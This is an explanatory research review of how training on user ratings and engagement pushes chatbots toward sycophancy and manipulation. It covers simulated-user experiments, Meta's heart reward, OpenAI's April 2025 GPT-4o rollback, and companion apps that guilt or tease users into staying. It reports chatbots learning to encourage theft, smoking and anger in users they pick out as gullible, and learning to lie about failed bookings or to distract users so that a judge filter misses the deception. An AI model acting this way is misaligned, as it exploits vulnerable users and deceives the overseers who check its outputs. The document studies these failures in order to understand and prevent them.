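The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. This surprised the researchers, because the method can only strengthen replies that the chatbot produces, and the original model rarely produced harmful ones in most settings. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem says she is thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and tells her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

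Anger and violence were among the twelve problems in the therapy setting. In one situation, a coworker has spilled coffee on the user's documents, and the user wonders whether it would feel good to yell at her. The researchers set up such users to reward encouragement, so the results don't measure how many real people would do the same. But they show that a chatbot with ordinary safety training can quickly learn to encourage even violence if the ratings reward it.

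### Singling out gameable users

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users were gameable, meaning that a chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. The rest preferred advice that was good for them.

Before answering, the chatbot saw a short profile that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank, so it might persist below 2%.

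Even when few users are gameable, encouraging them can raise ratings if a reliable clue identifies them. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points. Now suppose 90% of gameable users mention that they trust the chatbot completely, and only 1% of other users do. Someone who mentions it then has a 65% chance of being gameable, so encouraging only the people who mention it raises their average rating by about 0.3 points. If 10% of other users mentioned it, that chance would fall to 16%, and encouraging the people who mention it would lower their average rating.

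A chatbot can learn to pick out gameable users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and learned it faster than when the profiles called people gullible. The researchers suggest that calling a user gullible had made the chatbot more careful with them.

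In another follow-up, the starting situations gave no clue about which users were gameable, so the chatbot could tell them from the others only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. A chatbot in this position would benefit from sending a message that makes the two kinds of user respond differently, much as the self-driving car benefited from nudging towards another driver's lane.

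When real users choose whether to rate a message, gameable users might also supply more than their share of the ratings. If they were 2% of users but rated one message in 20, while everyone else rated one in 1,000, they would provide about half of all ratings. The simulation did not include this effect because every conversation received a rating.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to stop the chatbot from learning these behaviours. One was to add examples from public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did not reduce the harm in the therapy setting by much.

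The added safety data improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). A company that relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved. The tests were also poor at detecting the harm without this data. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training, probably because the test questions did not contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

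The other approach was to filter the training data. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each conversation and discarded those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a detailed set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

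In the booking setting, filtering changed the form of the deception. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to say that a failed booking had gone through. The judge could recognise that lie, so few such conversations reached the training data. Users still gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, but the chatbot could get good ratings by distracting them from the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Training made these conversations more common because the judge often let them through, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the booking tool and that hiding the tool's errors counted as deception.

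In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed the filter. A filter that judges one conversation at a time can therefore miss a trend that builds over many rounds of training.

The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. In almost every case, the chatbot justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, even though training had never rewarded the written reasoning. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. It does suggest that asking this chatbot to think first would not have prevented the harm.

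### Do other models behave the same way?

Williams and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again rose significantly. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later tested eleven other models in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the settings, made half of the users gameable, and measured how much more harmfully each model behaved towards those users than towards the others.

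Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84), but more when giving advice on a risky action (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). In one of the advice conversations, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot replies that she would "be a fool not to try".

Eshuijs and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the chatbot's role and partly to how it could recognise gameable users. In therapy conversations, the chatbot acted as a counsellor, and the profile described the user's character. In the other two settings, it was a general assistant and had to infer from users' writing that they wanted validation or held fixed political views. Larger models may be better at such inferences, and therefore better at exploiting people.

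Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, group-relative training, which compared five answers to the same message. A reply that the chatbot gives once in 100 conversations would appear in only about 5% of such groups. With KTO, the same reply has an 80% chance of appearing somewhere in a batch of 160, and if it gets a high rating, it can become one of only ten thumbs-up examples. They argue that group-relative training gives a model's earlier safety training more chance to keep harmful replies out. Training on replies the model did not write removed some of that protection.

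Most earlier safety tests of the models did not predict which would become harmful. The exception was the sycophancy test in the action-advice setting, where models that did well on it later exploited gameable users less. With only eleven models, correlations like these can easily mislead. The models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the replication supports the original finding but does not show how a current frontier model would behave.

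Williams and colleagues also tested whether planning further ahead made the chatbot more harmful. They rewarded it over as many as ten turns of conversation, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result does not contradict the finding that simulated recommenders that planned ahead learned to polarise their users.

The largest gap in this research is that it didn't include real people. Repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real users who are struggling with addiction or violence would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. But companies have trained chatbots on ordinary users' ratings, and two have described the results.

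### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, can add a heart to any of its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which messages would get one. They then used its predictions as a reward in training a language model with 70 billion parameters, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so they increased the share of hearted messages in the predictor's training data to one in ten.

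They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward made the chatbot more cheerful, and it used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Because the versions were otherwise trained alike, the increase is good evidence that the reward taught the chatbot to draw affectionate reactions from real people. The experiment did not measure what users felt, and some may have reacted out of politeness.

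The increase in "bye" came from a flaw in the signal. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas the earlier rewards for getting a reply had led to more follow-up questions.

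The heart reward also conflicted with safety. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the predictor gave low scores to some correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples from the predictor's training data, but this barely helped. They relied on the separate safety reward instead, and safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

A chatbot that attracts more hearts also produces more training data for the next predictor. With 28% more hearts, Meta could collect the same number from 22% fewer messages. But the chatbot received the same reward for a predicted heart whether or not that heart would be useful for training the next predictor, so the extra data was a by-product.

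### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly and had changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". A chatbot that people liked could therefore also provoke unpleasant emotions, but OpenAI did not report how often this happened or whether users who became angrier gave more thumbs-up.

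ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing how much each reward signal counts can have this effect even if no individual reward changes. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.82 and the flattering one 0.69. If they count for 50%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training starts to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the weights on its reward signals.

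User approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some users. They preferred the answers from the best performer, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

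The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the other tests generally looked good. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable user data and the impressions of a few experts. It chose the data and later called that the wrong decision.

This release process was an outer loop that selected for user approval. Like population-based training, it could also select for later effects, such as whether someone comes back the next day. But choosing once from a handful of versions can only favour a behaviour that one of them already has. Repetition makes the loop more powerful, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

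It is still unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up reward. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and used fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. Neither account compares the same update with and without the new reward, which would settle the question.

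Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the March version that OpenAI restored. The reward added in April cannot have caused sycophancy that was already there in March, but it may have amplified a tendency that came from somewhere else, perhaps from earlier training on human preferences.

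### Do people prefer validating answers?

Experiments with people support the claim that validation earns better ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with human advisers. On questions about personal matters, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

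The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The other two experiments used invented conflicts and single replies.

Participants rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were 13% more willing to return to the endorsing chatbot for similar questions. Talking to it left them 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Users can therefore give better ratings to answers that make a quarrel harder to resolve.

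A warm, human style had no detectable effect on quality ratings in the experiment that tested it, which suggests that people responded more to the chatbot's verdict than to its tone. There was no neutral version, so participants may have been marking down the criticism instead of rewarding the validation. In either case, training on such ratings would reward a chatbot for taking the user's side. However, the experiments did not measure emotion, or whether people who said they intended to return did so.

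Records of real conversations show a similar pattern, but they are harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to look for what they call disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their values. Distorted beliefs were the most common type, and the severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

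In one group of these emotionally charged conversations, Claude passed judgement on people the user was in conflict with and praised confrontational plans with phrases such as "kill shot". Users then cited its judgements to justify increasingly aggressive behaviour towards neighbours, relatives and others. This is much like the anger that OpenAI described, though the study did not measure whether Claude had made anyone angrier.

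Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for each of the three kinds. But users volunteered these ratings, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The same users might have liked a more balanced answer even better.

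Ratings also depended on whether people recognised the harm. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, but those who had sent a message Claude drafted, or otherwise acted against their own values, gave much worse ones. This second group often expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". That regret helped the researchers identify the cases, so the low ratings are not surprising. Still, the ratings suggest that a thumbs-down can penalise harm that users notice during the conversation, but not harm they never notice or discover only later.

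Users' preference for disempowering answers in their ratings does not necessarily carry over into training. The researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from a chatbot. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. The other goals in the model's training may have offset users' preference for such answers, but they did not produce a preference against them.

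### What laboratories say about user feedback

Sharma and colleagues, two of them from Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central role in training assistants, although companies now also use synthetic data based on written principles. Han and colleagues describe training on hearts as a practical way to serve Meta's users, provided that other goals limit it. They recommend checking how a new model affects predicted hearts before releasing it, and separately checking qualities such as accuracy and safety.

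OpenAI still calls user feedback critical to its decisions. After the April failure, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. Such a rule could have stopped HH. It adds a human judgement that is separate from the process of selecting for users' approval, but it works only if that judgement prevails when the company badly wants the extra users.

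OpenAI also planned to change what it rewards. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failure, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help with advice that people regret a week later. But measuring satisfaction over a longer period also rewards a system for making people depend on it, and HH had already done well on daily return visits.

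A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI still pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people may also return for other reasons. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The chatbot may have harmed them, or they may have turned to it because they were already struggling. In either case, judging satisfaction by return visits would place them among ChatGPT's most satisfied users.

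In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some people found it cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be roughly 100,000 people. Many objected, partly because the newer model seemed cold by comparison. If OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by loyalty, these users would count in GPT-4o's favour.

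## Companion apps that play on emotion when users leave

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, some people attached to the model protested. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, involve smaller partings every day. Users often say goodbye before they close the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them there with one more message.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied that message in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In logs from three chatbots, they first found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye, and on some chatbots the share exceeded half in the longest conversations. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas explains that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and an app that earns money from engagement has an incentive to act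 on it.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and sent a stock goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and sorted the 1,200 replies by hand. The paper's abstract calls these real farewells, although they were all simulated.

Five of the apps used emotional tactics, in 37.4% of their answers on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, used none in 200 answers.

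The table lists the six tactics. The third column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative answers. These shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some answers combined tactics. The last two columns come from experiments with people.

| Tactic | What the answer does | Share | Further messages | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | Signs off | | 0.23 | 46 |
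| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Claims that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user has yet to hear or see | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | Acts as if the user needs permission to leave | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
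| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on regardless | 3% | – | – |

### How much longer people stayed

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then had to say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a kind farewell or with one of five tactics copied from the audit. The experiments did not test ignoring the goodbye. People could then end the conversation or carry on for up to ten more minutes.

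All five tactics kept people longer and made them write more. The most effective was a hint: "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who read it stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.60 further messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages after the kind farewell. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase, comes from this comparison, but the hint added less than a minute and a half. The participants were leaving because the experiment told them to, so people with a pressing reason to leave might have been harder to keep.

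A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint after conversations of either 5 or 15 minutes. It worked equally well after both, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on users having much of a relationship with the app.

### Curiosity, anger and manners

After the first experiment, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty the chatbot's answer had made them, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues used mediation analysis, which checks whether a tactic raises an emotion and whether people who feel more of that emotion also write more. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but for none of the extra time. Curiosity helped explain all three increases when the chatbot hinted at something it hadn't yet told the user. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increases, even though some of the answers seem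 designed to make people feel guilty.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work. The researchers randomised the tactics but not the emotions, and people reported their feelings only after they finished chatting. Some may have become angry while arguing with the chatbot, instead of arguing because they were angry. The result for enjoyment is stronger because the second experiment found it too. In that experiment, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left expected enjoyment at about 57.

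The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after the chatbot's answer. In about three quarters of them, users repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of users replied politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% pushed back. One wrote, "Are you threatening me?" Much of the apparent extra engagement was therefore people trying to say goodbye again. Politeness may explain more of the extra messages than any of the four emotions on the questionnaire.

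The training signal would affect which tactic a chatbot learned. The hint drew more than twice as many messages as coercive restraint, but they averaged about five words each, compared with ten. The two tactics therefore drew nearly the same number of words in total, 17.4 and 16.1. Rewarding the number of messages would favour arousing curiosity, but rewarding the number of words would favour provoking anger almost as much.

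### The wish to quit

In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Coercive restraint raised this rating from 46 to 74 points, and emotional neglect raised it to 70. The hint and the complaint about leaving too soon had no detectable effect. The neutral answer was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), so the hint might have seemed worse compared with a kinder goodbye. People were also predicting what they would do with an app they had never used.

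De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. Yet participants rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral answer, so they seem to have noticed it but not minded enough to leave. In a later summary of the research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity keeps people for less time when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

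A company that tracked cancellations as well as messages would have reason to drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing, but not the hint, which kept people longest and did not measurably reduce their goodwill.

### Learned or written?

The cause of these tactics is unknown. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that they could come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, but do not determine which. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) finds the same uncertainty about manipulative chatbot behaviour in general. Outsiders cannot look up the answer because companies rarely disclose the rewards they train on.

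People write some appeals of this kind. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a notice that Character.AI showed to users who were deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". The notice is part of the app's interface, so an employee presumably wrote or approved it. It doesn't show where the chatbots' own answers come from.

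There is certainly an incentive to learn the tactics. Chai's engagement training counted the last message of a conversation as a failure, and a polite answer to a goodbye is usually the last message. A reward model trained on such labels should give higher scores to almost any answer that keeps the user typing than to a polite goodbye.

But Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. Its models may have changed since it published that method, and its rivals may train harder for engagement. The mix of tactics is also hard to explain by optimisation alone. If the apps had thoroughly learned which answers keep people, most of the manipulative answers should be hints, but only 16% were. Emotional neglect, which drew the fewest messages and put people off, made up 21%.

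Role-play may explain part of this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random. A character written as a jealous lover might grab the user's arm because that fits the story. This explanation works less well for Replika, which offers each user a single supportive companion and still used the tactics in 31% of its answers.

Extra training data is an unlikely motive. Weighting each tactic's effect by how often the apps used it gives about 1.3 extra messages per manipulative answer. If people say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations and the apps respond manipulatively 37% of the time, an app gains roughly one extra user message for every 9 to 18 conversations. A gain this small would be hard to detect even in a test that compared two versions of the whole app. It could be easier to detect with a reward model that scores single messages.

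### Inferring a policy from conversations

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, tried to work backwards from what chatbots do. They used about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1. They sorted each user message into one of five states, such as inner distress or a request for help, and each answer into one of seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a reward that would explain the observed answers. From this it estimates a policy, π(a | s), which is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer of type a to a user in state s:

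π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of that answer under the inferred reward, so answers with higher values are more likely.

When users were distressed, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, and GPT-4.1 responded to inner distress with more advice than either of them. Replika's questions could be a product of engagement training, since earlier experiments found that rewarding chatbots for getting user replies makes them ask more questions. But good listeners also ask questions, and Chu and colleagues treat follow-up questions as helpful to people in distress. The same behavior could come from very different training goals, and they acknowledge that their method cannot recover the goal a company trained for.

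The audit also included four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1. The model became about 8 percentage points less likely each week to answer inner distress with a follow-up question, and it increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. A chatbot learning to prolong conversations would probably do the opposite. GPT-4.1 could remember earlier sessions, so its answers might have changed without retraining. The audit provides little evidence about partings because none of its categories covers goodbyes. It also includes few conversations with the companion apps, 47 with Replika and 98 with Character.AI.

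Some evidence does point to training, but it concerns general-purpose models. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who became steadily more attached to a chatbot, in 800 conversations with eight models from four companies. That model and a second one each judged how far every answer encouraged the attachment. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text that shapes how it behaves, matters more than the model's size.

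The judges reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, though they ranked the eight models in the same order. Even if post-training is responsible, companies use different example conversations and written principles as well as different rewards, so the result does not identify engagement as the cause.

### Varying the dose

The farewell experiments tested one message at a time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested the effects of a chatbot that seeks a relationship over a month. They used a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama and trained a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activity, to represent humour, claimed feelings, self-disclosure and interest in the user. Adding the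 vector, multiplied by a number λ, makes the model more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal.

The researchers made five versions, with λ running from −1 to 1. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, to talk with for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some people discussed personal matters and others politics. The table compares the versions designed to encourage a relationship with the user with those designed to discourage one.

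| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |

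Liking and attachment peaked at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5, and people reacted less well to the strongest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. Of the five doses they tested, the one closest to this value had the largest effects.

In the first session, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot scored 11 points higher for how engaging they were, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

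At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, about twice the rate in a separate group that had talked to the chatbot only once. Relationship-seeking versions did not clearly raise this rate overall. Attachment grew even as people's arousal after conversations fell over the month in every group.

These results matter for training because companies often collect preferences from single conversations, when relationship-seeking chatbots appeal most. Waiting a month would only partly correct this. Relationship-seeking versions would have a smaller advantage in how much people liked them, but a company that measured how much people missed the chatbot would still choose one, even though it had no detectable benefit for their wellbeing.

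Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Noisy ratings would put some people in that group anyway, so the comparison between versions is more informative. They estimate that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. The trial shows that relationship-seeking produces attachment, but it doesn't show that any system learned to seek attachment, because the researchers set how relationship-seeking each version was.

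### Dependence and relief

Some users describe their dependence as addiction. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about it and identified three types, centred on role-play, companionship and the endless pursuit of information. They attributed the appeal of all three to getting exactly what one wants with hardly any effort. Dependence may therefore develop without any provocation. People who write on Reddit about being addicted are not typical users, so the study cannot show how common the problem is.

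Other users find real support in chatbots. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 adults in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. They valued a listener who was always available and did not judge them, and one had stopped going to therapy partly because of the cost. Some also described becoming dependent, and kept using the chatbots although they knew the risks.

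There is also evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness. Singh and colleagues cite two studies in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as contact with a person, and another in which some Replika users credited their companion with stopping suicidal thoughts. De Freitas's earlier research found that companions reduce loneliness because people feel heard. Other studies link companion use with greater loneliness, though this may be because lonely people are more likely to seek them out.

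Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial found no change in a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. Both results could be right. Relief from loneliness may fade over weeks of use, as some of the improvement in mood did during the trial, or it may be greatest for very lonely people, who would be rare in a sample of the general population. An app can offer companionship without playing on emotion when users leave, as Flourish's 200 answers show.

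### Which rules reach the training signal

American rules mostly govern what happens in the conversation. As enacted in 2025, the companion chatbot laws of New York and California require services to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the two laws with China's draft rules and describes the American approach as leaving the relationship to the user's own choice, except in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Neither law, as enacted, limits what a company may reward in training or which conversations it may train on.

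Telling users that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to make the farewell tactics much less effective. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that almost all users already realise they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. The farewell experiments support this, because participants knew they were talking to an AI and the tactics still kept them in the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics fit the European Union's legal language on manipulative techniques. A rule against such techniques would apply to the message whether a chatbot had learned it or an employee had written it.

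China's rules come closest to regulating the training signal. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services for the public in China that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and communication style.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the draft would have let providers train on users' interactions only with each user's separate consent. It also called for measures against addiction and self-harm, which apply to the conversations themselves. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that the consent rule would make such data almost impossible to obtain. A summary of the final rules by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a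 ban on training with interaction data or sensitive personal information and mentions no exception for consent. The summary may have left out an exception, so the final rule may be stricter than the draft or much the same.

A complete ban on training with users' conversations would stop a companion from learning directly from the reactions it provokes. A consent rule would still allow training on conversations from users who agree, and the users most attached to a companion may also be the most willing to share theirs. If so, the training data would over-represent the people most easily persuaded to stay by an emotional appeal.

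Even a complete ban might not stop a provider from testing two versions on users and keeping the one they return to more often, because that comparison needs only usage figures. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China and probably don't cover services used only for research and development.

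## Which training arrangements weaken or strengthen the pressure

How much a system gains from provoking people depends on several parts of its training and testing, because a company that is limited in what it may train on can still choose between versions of the system. The table compares the eight cases, and its last column gives the benefit that best explains each: reward, more data, more information or easier prediction.

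| Case | Who reacts | What the system logs | How far ahead the reward looks | Does its behaviour gather the next data? | What selects between versions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing cars | Nearby drivers | Driving | One short manoeuvre | Yes, during the drive | Nothing | Information |
| Watch-time predictor | Viewers | Minutes watched | No further than current data | Yes, by promoting videos | Nothing | None needed, as feedback is enough |
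| Simulated recommenders | Simulated users | Clicks and choices | From one step to a whole session | Yes | An outer loop, in one study | Easier prediction or reward |
| Facebook | Friends, groups and strangers | Reactions, comments, reshares | One viewing, plus later reshares | Yes | Managers, partly by MSI | Reward |
| X | Readers | Likes, replies, reports | One viewing | Yes | The company, using tests on users | Reward |
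| Chatbots trained on replies | Users | Replies, laughter, length | One reply to a whole conversation | Only if the company redeploys them | Tests on users, at some companies | Reward |
| Chatbots trained on ratings | Users who choose to rate | Thumbs and hearts | One reply to several turns | Yes, between rounds | Best score, or tests on users | Reward |
| Companion apps | Users who are leaving | Mostly undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed | Yes, if the company trains on chats | Mostly undisclosed | Probably reward |

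Provocation does not require a long horizon. Most of the reward for the rankers at Facebook and X came from immediate responses, and provocative posts did well because people replied to them straight away. The horizon mattered more in the simulations where a recommender had to give up clicks at first and recover them later.

Most of these systems also learn only from people who choose to react. A reader can scroll past a post, and a user can ignore the rating buttons, so the log contains little data from people who had no strong feelings.

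### Ratings from people who choose to rate

Cunningham and colleagues report that a small fraction of users and items commonly accounts for most engagement, and that some people use controls such as "see less" much more than others. Hearts on Meta's chatbot were similarly rare and uneven. Raters are therefore few and unrepresentative, but this evidence does not show what they felt. The idea that strong emotion makes people rate is partly an assumption, though a plausible one, because rating takes a little effort and someone with a mild opinion has little reason to bother.

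Suppose a chatbot gives reply A to 1,000 users and reply B to another 1,000. Reply A mildly pleases most people. Reply B delights a minority and annoys the rest, but few of them are annoyed enough to press a feedback button.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Users pleased | 700 | 300 |
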